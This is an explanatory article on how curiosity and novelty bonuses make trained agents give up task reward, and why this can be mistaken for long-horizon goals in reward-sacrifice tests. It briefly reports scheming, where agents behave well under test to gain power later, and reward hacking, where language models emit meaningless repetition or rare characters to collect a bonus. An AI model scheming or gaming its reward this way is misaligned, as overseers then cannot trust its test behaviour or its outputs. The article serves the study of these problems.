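# How curiosity and novelty bonuses lead trained agents to give up reward, and how to tell this from a long-horizon goal

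## Reward, exploration and tests of how far ahead an agent looks

Reinforcement learning methods train software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to make high rewards more frequent. Researchers have used these methods to train game-playing programs and robots, and AI companies now use them to train language models. In many tasks, rewards are so rare that trial and error alone doesn't work. A common remedy is to add a bonus for reaching situations that are new to the program or hard for it to predict. To collect this bonus, a program will sometimes give up task reward it already knows how to get. This can look like the behaviour of a program that gives up reward today because it has a goal far in the future. AI safety testers want to tell the two apart, since only the second involves looking far ahead.

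### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is a program that acts on an environment. In the standard loop (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), the agent receives an observation at each time step and uses a rule called its policy to turn what it has observed into an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Many tasks divide into episodes, such as single games of chess, and the environment resets after each one.

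An agent that cared only about the next reward would play chess badly, so the usual objective is the return, a sum over all the rewards still to come:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the faster route is slightly better. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. With γ = 0.95, the interaction would then last about 20 steps on average, or two seconds if each step takes a tenth of a second.

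"Agent" can mean either the policy, which in modern systems is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or the learning algorithm, which changes those parameters in response to reward. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) formalises this distinction. A learning algorithm chooses actions based on everything that has happened since training began, whereas the policy it has learned needs only the current state. When training ends, developers typically freeze the parameters and keep the policy, which no longer learns from reward or receives a bonus. If the frozen policy still seeks novelty, it does so because of how training set its parameters, and someone testing it may not know that a bonus was ever used.

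### Why rare rewards call for a bonus

A learner must sometimes take actions that look worse than the best one it knows, or it will never discover that something better exists. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a certain reward of 21. Butterflies usually lay their eggs on the best food around, but one time in ten a neighbouring bush is better, and going to look reduces the caterpillar's reward by 5. If the discount factor γ is small, the best possible learner stays on the weed. If γ is large enough, it goes to look, because a good bush would feed it for a long time and a bad one would mean only the journey there and back.

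Calculating the value of every such trip takes far too much computation in realistic tasks, so simple algorithms explore by occasionally acting at random. This fails when rewards are rare. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the examples of a maze that gives a reward only at the exit and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. If the sequence consists of 20 choices between two actions, with one right answer each time, random behaviour will complete it about once in a million attempts. Until then, every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm cannot rank one above another.

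The bonus fills this silence. At every step the agent's reward becomes

r = r_ext + β·r_int

where r_ext is the extrinsic reward, the one for the task itself, and r_int is the intrinsic reward, which the training program computes from the agent's own experience. It might be high for a place the agent has seldom visited, or for an outcome it failed to predict. The bonus weight β (beta) sets the exchange rate between the two. The learning algorithm then maximises the discounted sum of r, and nothing in that sum records which part came from the task. If β·r_int in an unfamiliar corridor exceeds the task reward available at a familiar spot, the algorithm will, other things equal, train the agent to enter the corridor. Leaving reliable task reward in this way, in order to visit or observe something else, is reward-forgoing exploration. The designers want some of it, since it is how the agent finds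 the exit of the maze.

How much an agent explores depends heavily on β, the weight on its exploration bonus. Developers usually fix β in advance and tune it by hand, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) tested values of β from 0 to 5 in a small world of four connected rooms. When β was too low, the agent got stuck and was unlikely to try new areas. At β = 5, it practically ignored the task reward until the bonus had faded.

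Many designers therefore shrink the bonus as training goes on. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if the bonus persists, the trained policy may not be close to the best one for the task. More generally, Lidayan and colleagues note that a policy that is optimal for the mixed reward is usually not optimal for the original one.

### The reward-sacrifice test

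How far ahead a trained agent's goals reach matters for safety because an agent with distant goals might behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this possibility. One prerequisite, in Carlsmith's analysis, is that the agent cares about consequences beyond the end of the training episode. Such an agent might pass every test its developers set while it waited for a better opportunity, so good behaviour under test would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. An agent that cares only about what happens within the episode has much less reason to wait, though Carlsmith adds that it can still deceive its overseers during the episode, especially if the episode is long.

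An obvious way to look for distant goals is a reward-sacrifice test, in which the agent chooses between some reward now and a larger reward later. If it gives up the immediate reward, the tester infers that its goals reach at least as far as the later one. Carlsmith describes a version in which an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself each day or pass a reward of 10 to the next day's agent.

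Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested how far ahead an agent looks by varying only its discount factor, γ. The agent had two actions. The first paid 4 at once and sent the agent back to the start. The second paid nothing for five steps and then 1,000 on the sixth. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 and always waiting earned 33,000. The experimenters raised γ from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. At 0.4 and below, the agent took the small reward every time. At 0.6 and above, it always waited. At 0.5, it switched erratically between the two.

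The table shows this behaviour alongside two values discounted to the moment of choice, one for six payments of 4 and one for a single payment of 1,000 on the sixth step.

| γ | Six payments of 4 | 1,000 on the sixth step | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 | took the 4 |
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 10.2 | took the 4 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 31.3 | wavered |
| 0.6 | 9.5 | 77.8 | waited |

Calculated exactly, the two options have equal value near γ = 0.36, somewhat below the point where the agent's behaviour changed. The agent chose by sampling possible futures, and Lamont and colleagues attribute its inconsistent choices at 0.5 to inaccuracy in that search. The same inaccuracy probably explains why it didn't wait at 0.4, where waiting was already worth more. A tester who saw the agent refuse to wait could therefore have slightly underestimated its γ, but one who saw it wait consistently could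 correctly conclude that it gave weight to a reward six steps away.

That second inference is safe because the agent had nothing to find out and received no bonus for exploring. It did not learn anything. Lamont and colleagues chose a planner with a complete and correct model of its small world precisely to remove uncertainty. The weight it placed on future reward was therefore the only reason to pass up the 4.

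The behaviour of trained agents is harder to interpret. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) trained agents in a task where cooperating reduced reward by half a point at the current step and added a full point at the next. They set the discount factor, γ, to 0, so the training objective gave the later point no weight and a myopic agent should never have cooperated. Simple policy-gradient learners behaved as expected. But with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, agents in three of five runs went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

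These agents did give up reward, but because of how they estimated the value of cooperating, not because they had learned to look ahead. An agent that mostly repeats itself will usually have cooperated on the previous step whenever it cooperates now. The point earned by the earlier choice therefore arrives as the agent makes the present one, which makes cooperating now seem more valuable than it is. Adding an outer layer of training, which copied the more successful agents and discarded the others, also produced cooperation in agents with γ = 0.

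*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes a related problem in recommendation systems. If a system picks items one at a time but its owners repeatedly retrain it on a measure such as total viewing time per session, it in effect optimises over the longest period that measure covers. The discount factor γ that a developer sets therefore does not reliably show how far ahead the resulting system looks.

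Testers usually present this choice to language models in words. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment that offered models either $1,000 now or between half and thirty times that amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months. The researchers estimated the sum that a model treated as equal to $1,000 today for each delay, and used those sums to draw its discount curve. The curve for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) was smooth and hyperbolic, a shape often fitted to people's choices, in which value drops quickly at first and more slowly later.

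Later work gives reasons to doubt such curves. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates three to eight times lower than those of human subjects, which taken alone would suggest very patient systems. The same paper gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, a deadline of one to five years and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. Only the $20,000 could arrive before the deadline, but the model picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Several frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested did not respond to changes in the delay and the premium for waiting in the regular way that ordinary discounting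 predicts. These tests also have a more basic weakness, which is that a model gives up nothing when it answers a question about imaginary dollars. Its answer is therefore at best indirect evidence of what it would do if waiting meant giving up reward.

### Foresight or a habit of exploring

In a reward-sacrifice test, giving up reward now counts as evidence that an agent cares about later outcomes. But an agent trained with novelty bonuses may give up reward for another reason. Suppose a developer trains an agent in a building full of rooms, with a bonus for entering unfamiliar ones, then freezes the policy and tests it. One room gives a small, steady reward, and a long corridor that the agent has hardly ever seen leads to a much larger one. The agent leaves the room and goes down the corridor. It may have a long-horizon objective, a learned goal about the distant future for which it accepts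 losses now. It could equally have residual curiosity, a habit of seeking novelty that outlived the bonus, in which case it would have gone down the corridor even with no reward at the end.

In machine learning, an agent's behaviour often fits two goals equally well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and during training this looked the same as pursuing the coin. Similarly, when an agent gives up reward, a novelty bonus and a long-horizon goal may both explain the choice, but they predict different behaviour in situations the test did not include.

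Carlsmith asks whether an AI system trained to help with science could end up with a general "curiosity drive" instead. If training pushes hard for maximum reward, Carlsmith thinks this is fairly unlikely, because following its curiosity would sometimes make the system less helpful, and training would penalise the difference. An exploration bonus weakens that argument. While the bonus lasts, it rewards the agent for detours that the task reward alone would discourage, and training reinforces a detour wherever β·r_int is larger than the task reward lost.

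## Count-based bonuses and the arithmetic of giving up reward

The simplest novelty bonus depends only on counting. The training program keeps a tally for each action in each situation, and when the agent takes an action for the nth time, the program adds

β/√n

to its reward. The first try earns β, the fourth earns half as much and the hundredth a tenth. With a rule this simple, one can calculate how much task reward an agent will give up before it goes back to what it knows.

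### Why the bonus shrinks as it does

*An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) builds this bonus from interval estimation, an older method for choosing between slot machines. A gambler who doesn't know the machines' average payoffs calculates each machine's average so far and a margin of error, then plays the machine with the highest average plus margin. That machine is close to the best if its margin is small, and playing it teaches the gambler more about its payoff if the margin is large.

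For payoffs between 0 and 1, Strehl and Littman use the margin

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

where n is the number of plays and δ is the accepted risk that the true average lies outside the margin. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.27 after 25 plays and 0.14 after 100, so halving the error takes four times as much data. The bonus has the same 1/√n shape because it stands in for the margin. It is an allowance for how much better an option might be than it has looked so far.

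Strehl and Littman extended the idea to tasks with many situations, or states, where an action also affects what the agent can do next. Their agent estimates the value of an action as its average reward so far, plus γ times the estimated value of the state it leads to, plus β/√n. They proved that, with a suitable β, the agent will very probably act almost optimally on all but a limited number of steps. With a bonus that shrinks faster, the agent would give up less reward, but the bonus can fade before the agent has learned enough. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2009 result by Kolter and Ng that no bonus of β/n or less can provide this kind of guarantee.

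### A worked example

Suppose an agent has two actions. The familiar one gives 1 unit of task reward per step, and the agent has used it so often that its bonus is negligible. The new one gives no task reward, only the bonus. Let β = 5 and γ = 0, so the agent compares the actions only by their immediate reward plus bonus.

| Use of the new action (n) | Bonus, 5/√n | Choice | Task reward given up so far |
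|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | new | 1 |
| 4 | 2.50 | new | 4 |
| 9 | 1.67 | new | 9 |
| 16 | 1.25 | new | 16 |
| 24 | 1.02 | new | 24 |
| 25 | 1.00 | tie, so back to the familiar | 24 |

The agent prefers the new action while 5/√n is greater than 1, so while n is below 25. It gives up 24 units of task reward, then returns to the old action for good. Over those 24 steps it collects about 42 units of bonus, so it gains on the mixed reward it is maximising.

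The agent needed no foresight to do this, because each of its 24 choices gave more immediate reward, counting the bonus, than the alternative. Someone who recorded only the task reward would see the agent turn down a certain reward 24 times in a row. If a large reward happened to follow, the agent would seem to have been patiently working toward it.

In the delayed-reward test that Lamont and colleagues ran, short-sighted planners took a reward of 4 immediately instead of waiting six steps for 1,000. If the nth use of the waiting action also earned a bonus of 10/√n, an agent with γ = 0 would wait all six steps, because even the sixth bonus, about 4.08, is more than 4. It would reach the 1,000, and a tester who didn't know about the bonus would conclude that it looks at least six steps ahead.

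If the new action yields Δ less task reward than the familiar one, the agent takes it about (β/Δ)² times and loses Δ each time, so the total loss is about β²/Δ. In the example, β is 5 and the loss is 24 units. Doubling β to 10 raises the loss to 99, and halving β to 2.5 lowers it to 6. At β = 1 the agent never leaves the familiar action. Developers find β hard to set by hand partly because a modest error in it causes a much larger change in the loss.

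Because the total loss is divided by Δ, a slightly inferior action can lose the agent more reward than a worthless one, since the bonus takes much longer to fall below the difference. Suppose the new action gives a reward of 0.5 instead of nothing. Each use now loses only half a unit, but the agent keeps going until n reaches 100 and loses 49.5 units in all. The loss also grows with the number of new actions. Ten worthless ones, each with its own count, would lose the agent 240 units.

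Some versions keep the agent exploring forever. *Upper confidence bound* methods, a standard family of algorithms for slot-machine problems, use a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of steps so far. As t grows, the bonus for a neglected action slowly rises until the agent tries it again. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) notes that the total reward lost this way, known as regret, grows only with the logarithm of time. Replacing β² with 2 log t in the estimate above gives a loss of about 28 units after a million steps with a gap of 1, close to the 24 in the example.

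### What a positive discount factor adds

Raising γ by itself changes nothing in the two-action example. Both actions will still be available at the next step, whichever one the agent takes now, so it may as well first take the action with the larger sum of reward and bonus. γ starts to matter when the agent has to travel to reach something novel.

Suppose the new place lies at the end of a corridor that the agent knows well. The first three steps give neither task reward nor bonus, the fourth gives the bonus, and the agent is then back at the familiar spot. At γ = 0 it never sets out, because the first step gives no reward. At γ = 0.9 it compares 0.9³ times the bonus with the four task rewards it would miss, which are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. The trip is worthwhile if the bonus exceeds 4.72. With β = 5 the agent makes the trip once, gives up 4 units of task reward, and doesn't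 repeat it, since the bonus for a second visit would be only 3.54. The agent looks about four steps ahead, but it does so to get the bonus.

A designer who follows the theory will also set a larger β when γ is higher. When rewards of up to 1 arrive at every step, the discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9. Mistaken estimates can then lose the agent ten times as much reward as at γ = 0, so Strehl and Littman set β in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). If β = 5 were right at γ = 0, the same rule would give β = 50 at γ = 0.9, other things equal. Because the loss grows with β², the agent in the two-action example would then give up 2,499 units before it returned. The extra sacrifice would come from the larger weight on novelty, and a tester who used it to measure how far ahead the agent looks would get far too high an answer.

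All these figures depend on the count running over the whole of training. If it restarted with every episode, the agent could give up the 24 units of reward in each one.

### Pseudo-counts

Tallies work when the same situation comes up repeatedly. In a video game, the exact arrangement of pixels on the screen rarely recurs, so almost every image has a count of zero and looks equally new. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a density model, a program that learns which images are common and assigns each one a probability.

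The calculation has four steps:

1. Before the model learns from the current image x, record the probability ρ that it assigns to x.
2. Train the model on x once, and record the new probability ρ′. It should be higher, because the model has now seen x one more time.
3. Suppose the model had been counting all along. Then ρ would equal N/T, where N is the number of times x has occurred and T is the total number of images, and ρ′ would equal (N + 1)/(T + 1). Solving the two equations gives N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).
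4. Pay the agent a bonus proportional to 1/√N.

There is a handy approximation. Define the prediction gain, PG, as log ρ′ − log ρ, which measures how much one more look at x improved the model's prediction of it. When the probabilities are small, as they are for images,

N ≈ 1/(e^PG − 1)

If an image has come up 3 times in 100, a counting model gives it a probability of ρ = 0.03 before it appears again and ρ′ = 4/101, or about 0.0396, afterwards. The exact formula gives a pseudo-count of 3, and the approximation gives 3.1. If an image's probability rises by 1 per cent of its previous value, its pseudo-count is about 100. The more the model's prediction of an image improves after seeing it again, the more novel the image is.

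Unlike a tally, a good density model generalises, so an image the agent has never seen can still have a substantial pseudo-count if it resembles images it has seen. Bellemare and colleagues tested this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent stood still for 250,000 frames, walked up the screen for the next 250,000, and then repeated the cycle. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and rose with later ones, although the cars were in different places each time. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true counts, so the method measured relative familiarity better than it measured the number of visits.

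The method also depends on how the density model learns. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) lists two requirements: training on an image must not lower the probability the model assigns to it, and the model's learning rate must decline over time. The second requirement affects how much reward the agent gives up. Suppose the model instead moves its estimates a fixed 1 per cent of the way towards each image it trains on. The pseudo-count can then never exceed 99, even for an image the agent sees constantly, and with β = 5 the bonus never falls below 0.5. An agent given this bonus would never go back to a familiar action whose reward was less than 0.5.

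Bellemare and colleagues got their best-known result with the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, then perhaps the hardest of the Atari 2600 games that researchers commonly used. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to open a door. Most published agents scored close to zero. They trained an agent with a neural-network version of Q-learning, with and without the bonus. After 50 million frames, the agent without the bonus had seen 2 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the agent with it had seen 15 and scored 2,461 on average. That average rose to 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600. These were the best scores reported at the time.

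*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* used a bonus weight of only 0.05, and its formula gave a completely new image a bonus of 0.5. That was enough to drive exploration in *Montezuma's Revenge* because the game gives no reward on nearly every step, so the agent had almost no task reward to give up. Agents have more to lose in games with frequent rewards, and the bonus lowered the score in some of them. A second algorithm, A3C, failed to do clearly better than random play in 15 of 60 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. A 1/N bonus did worse than 1/√N by the end of training, and the experimenters suspected that it faded too abruptly.

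A pseudo-count measures how rare an observation is, but rare observations need not be informative. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, constructed a small example of this. A machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank from then on. Or it can play with the display, which keeps producing random digits and colours by a rule the agent already knows. It hears the alarm either way. The digits and colours give four possible observations, each with its own count, and spreading observations over several counts earns a larger total bonus than adding to one. Viteri and colleagues proved that over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the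 inspection. Such an agent gives up the only useful information available, so one can't assume that an agent sacrificing reward for a count bonus is doing so to learn something.

### Counting ideas in text

Count-based bonuses returned in 2025 as a way to train language models to reason. A model learning to solve mathematics problems usually receives a reward only for a correct final answer, after producing hundreds or thousands of tokens (short pieces of text). It tends to settle on a few familiar approaches. *Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced MERCI, a method that adds a bonus for unfamiliar reasoning. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists related bonuses that others have tried, based on a response's meaning and on the model's internal representation of it.

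Long passages of text repeat even less often than game screens, so MERCI also has to estimate its counts, which it does with random coin flips. Each time the model passes through a state, meaning the text so far, the training program flips 20 coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a small network to predict the results from a language model's internal representation of that text. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for each coin is the average of its past results in that state. After one visit, that average is +1 or −1, so its square is 1. After n visits, the flips partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/n. Averaging the squares of the network's 20 outputs gives an estimate of 1/n, and taking the square root gives the familiar 1/√n. Similar passages have similar internal representations, so they partly share a count.

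Zhang and colleagues found that models could easily earn an unrestricted bonus of this kind in useless ways. The network gave high scores to new lines of reasoning, but also to computer code, which was irrelevant in problems where the model couldn't run it. They describe models producing meaningless repetition or rare characters solely to collect the bonus. They therefore applied three filters. The first keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in each response (the top 30 per cent in the mathematics experiments). The second discards isolated high scores and keeps runs of neighbouring tokens, since a new idea usually takes more than one. The third removes content unrelated to solving the problem.

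MERCI also caps the bonus so that it cannot overwhelm the reward for correct answers. The underlying training method, GRPO, samples eight answers to each question and gives each one an *advantage*, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. MERCI adds the weighted bonus to the advantage, but the bonus can raise a positive advantage or shrink a negative one by at most half. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 can therefore rise only to −0.5, however novel it is, so training never reinforces it.

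The cap limits how much accuracy the model will give up for novelty, but doesn't reduce it to zero. In a group where half the answers are right, right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If novel answers always receive the largest bonus the cap allows, they score +1.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong. A novel approach that works 35 per cent of the time then has the same average advantage, 0.2, as a familiar one that works 60 per cent of the time. When all eight answers are wrong, none has an advantage over the rest, so the cap is zero and the bonus disappears. The bonus therefore can't help when the model has found no reward, which is when it helped the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

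The bonus produced modest gains. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. The bonus raised average accuracy from 40.5 to 42.2 per cent with GRPO, and from 42.2 to 44.9 per cent with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The team also measured how often the model found at least one right answer in many attempts, which is closer to what exploration is meant to improve. That rate rose from 65.8 to 67.4 per cent with GRPO and from 66.9 to 69.0 per cent with DAPO. The largest gain with GRPO was on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the rate rose from 50 to 60 per cent, or three more of the 30 problems. With a different model, accuracy on database queries rose by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

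Removing the third filter gave the clearest evidence that the novelty bonus can reduce task reward. Average accuracy fell to 38.9 per cent, below the 40.5 per cent that GRPO reached with no bonus, even though the cap and the other two filters were still in place.

*MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same first author, retested MERCI on two other small models. MERCI raised average accuracy by 1.9 points on each. A simpler bonus for varied output did slightly better on one model and slightly worse on the other, so counting had no clear advantage.

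The follow-up also examined what happens when a program counts wordings instead of ideas. In a tree search, which tries out many continuations of a partial solution, each new phrasing of an old idea gets its own count and earns a fresh bonus. The paper proves that if every inferior option comes in m equivalent versions with separate counts, the long-run loss of reward is m times as large, which generalizes the ten-action case above. Replacing the separate counts with coin-flip estimates, in both training and testing, raised average accuracy by 5.0 points on one model and 4.4 on the other. But sixteen updates on one branch raised the estimated count of differently worded branches with the same reasoning by only 5.5 per cent, so a rephrased idea would still earn most of the bonus for a new one.

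## Prediction-error bonuses and the noisy TV

A count is useful only if the training program can detect when a situation has come up before, which is hard for game screens and harder for text. Prediction-error bonuses avoid counting. A separate program, called a forward model, predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent gets a larger bonus the further the prediction is from what happens. The forward model improves with practice, so the bonus for familiar situations soon becomes small. But if the agent finds something that practice can't make predictable, such as a television showing random channels, the bonus never fades, and the agent can go on giving up task reward for it indefinitely.

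### Surprise as a reward

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the bonus as

r_int = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the current observation, a is the action and x′ is the next observation. The function φ (phi) condenses an observation into a shorter list of numbers, its features, and p is the probability the forward model assigned to the actual features of the next observation. With logarithms to base 2, the bonus is measured in bits. It is 1 bit if the model assigned the outcome a probability of 1/2, 3 bits if it assigned 1/8, and zero if it assigned 1.

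Burda and colleagues used a simpler version in their experiments. The forward model makes a single guess, f(x, a), and the bonus is the squared distance between that guess and the real features, ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖². This matches the formula above, up to constants, if the model's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its guess.

The choice of φ strongly affects how well the bonus works. If the model has to predict every pixel, small irrelevant details can dominate the error, and agents with pixel-based bonuses did badly in every environment where the team compared choices of φ. A popular alternative, which Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, is to learn inverse-dynamics features. A network learns to infer which action the agent took between two consecutive observations. Its only input is φ's encoding of those observations, so φ comes to encode whatever helps identify the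 action, such as the position of the player's character. Clouds drifting across the background don't help, so training doesn't push φ to encode them. The forward model predicts only the features in φ, so the clouds earn the agent no bonus, however unpredictably they move.

The filter can also remove too much. A gate that closes on a timer may matter to the task, but if the agent's actions don't affect it, φ may leave it out, and the agent will earn no bonus for learning about it. Burda and colleagues also tried random features, which come from a network that is never trained. Their advantage is that they stay the same throughout training, so the forward model has a stable target to predict.

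### Curious agents with no task

To see what such a bonus does by itself, Burda and colleagues trained agents without any task reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, simulated robots and 3D mazes. They recorded game scores but never used them in training. They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, because it would have helped agents learn to stay alive, which can be enough to score well in many games.

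The agents often scored well anyway. In 75 per cent of the Atari games, agents using inverse-dynamics features beat an agent that acted at random, and agents using random features did so in 70 per cent. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated, and so harder to predict, as the game goes on. The agent therefore collected points as a by-product. An agent playing 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* in parallel discovered 11 levels. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

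Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put new things along the path to a high score, so curious agents tend to score well too. But in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agents could do worse than random play.

The agents also learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the start of the game, where they earned less bonus because they had seen it many times and could predict it well. Someone who watched only their behaviour could easily have concluded that they valued the score or their own survival, though their reward included neither.

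A prediction-error bonus can also help with a task. In a preliminary test on five Atari games with rare rewards, Burda and colleagues added the bonus to the game score at a weight of 0.01, without tuning, and the score improved in four.

### Why some surprise never fades

The flaw appears when one works out the average bonus for an action. Let p* be the true probabilities of what happens next and p the forward model's probabilities. Then

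average bonus = −Σ p* log p = H(p*) + D(p* ‖ p)

The first term, H(p*) = −Σ p* log p*, is the entropy of the transition, the average surprise for an observer who knows the true probabilities. The second term, D(p* ‖ p) = Σ p* log(p*/p), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise.

Experience can reduce D, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, but not H, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty, or chance. With a perfect model, D is zero and the average bonus equals the entropy, H. The designer wanted to reward the agent for finding things the model had yet to learn, but the agent also earns a bonus for random outcomes.

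Suppose an agent can open a door or look at a TV. The door always leads to the same one of eight rooms, but the forward model starts by giving each room a probability of 1/8. The TV shows one of eight equally likely channels at random. At first, both actions earn a bonus of 3 bits. After a few tries, the model has learned where the door leads, and opening it earns almost nothing. Looking at the TV still earns 3 bits each time, because 1/8 is the correct probability for each channel.

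Suppose the task gives 1 unit of reward per step, watching the TV gives no task reward, and the bonus weight β is 0.5. Each look at the TV earns a weighted bonus of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the task gives, so the agent watches the TV. After 24 steps it has given up 24 units, the same as the agent with the count bonus in the earlier example. But that agent then went back to its task, while this one keeps watching and gives up another unit every step.

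A smaller β would help, but how small it must be depends on how many channels the TV has. With eight channels, the agent returns to the task if β is below 1/3. With 1,024 equally likely channels, each look yields 10 bits, so β would have to be below 0.1. At that weight, the bonus for the door would be at most 0.3, and the agent might never leave its task to open it.

A higher discount factor γ makes the problem worse, because the agent becomes willing to travel to the TV. Suppose the journey takes k steps, with no reward or bonus on the way. Going is worth γᵏ × 1.5/(1 − γ) and staying is worth 1/(1 − γ), so the agent goes if γᵏ is more than 2/3. At γ = 0.9 it will travel up to 3 steps, and at γ = 0.99 up to 40. A tester who saw the second agent travel 40 steps without reward would correctly conclude that it looks far ahead, but the agent makes the trip for the bonus it gets from watching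 static.

With the squared-error version, the remaining bonus is the variance of the features instead of the entropy. Suppose φ represents each channel as a list of eight numbers, with a 1 in that channel's place and zeros elsewhere. The best guess is 1/8 in every place, which gives a squared error of 0.875 on every look. At β = 0.5 the bonus is about 0.44, too little to draw the agent away from a task with a reward of 1. The bonus still never fades, but whether it traps the agent depends on the scale of the features.

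The noisy-TV problem can occur even when the TV isn't random. Burda and colleagues point out that a forward model will keep making errors about perfectly regular events if it is too small, learns badly or sees only part of the situation, and the agent will earn a bonus for those errors too.

### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues built a noisy TV, which researchers had long used as a thought experiment. They started with a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. No agent found the goal without a bonus, but agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

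The team then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically with both random and inverse-dynamics features. Inverse-dynamics features probably gave little protection because the agent controlled the channel. A change on the screen indicates that the agent took the channel-changing action, so training φ to predict actions encourages it to encode the picture.

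With long enough training, however, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently, so the noisy TV severely delayed them but did not trap them permanently. This may be partly because of the scale of the squared error, since a bonus that never fades can still be smaller than the reward for the goal. The experiment is also limited evidence that the bonus makes agents give up reward, because most of the lost time came before they had learned to reach the goal, when they had no reliable task reward to give up.

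Burda and colleagues didn't see the problem in their ordinary games, but Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found it in one of them, *Bank Heist*, by watching recordings of curious agents. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, robbing banks and dropping dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back, and the dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. An agent with inverse-dynamics features ended up endlessly leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite.

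This behaviour happened to score well because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car. But as the score rose, the agent covered much less of the maze and nearly stopped exploring, so the high score was misleading as evidence of good exploration.

### Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed to measure the noise and take it off the bonus. Their forward model makes two predictions, the next observation and the variance σ² of its own error. Training minimises

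error² / (2σ²) + (λ/2) · log σ²

A large σ² shrinks the first term, so the model can reduce its loss by predicting a high variance where its errors are large. The second term grows with σ², which stops the model from predicting a high variance everywhere. The agent earns a bonus of error² − η·σ², where η sets how much of the estimated noise to remove. In the TV example with eight-number features, the squared error and the true total variance are both 0.875, so the bonus is zero when η = 1.

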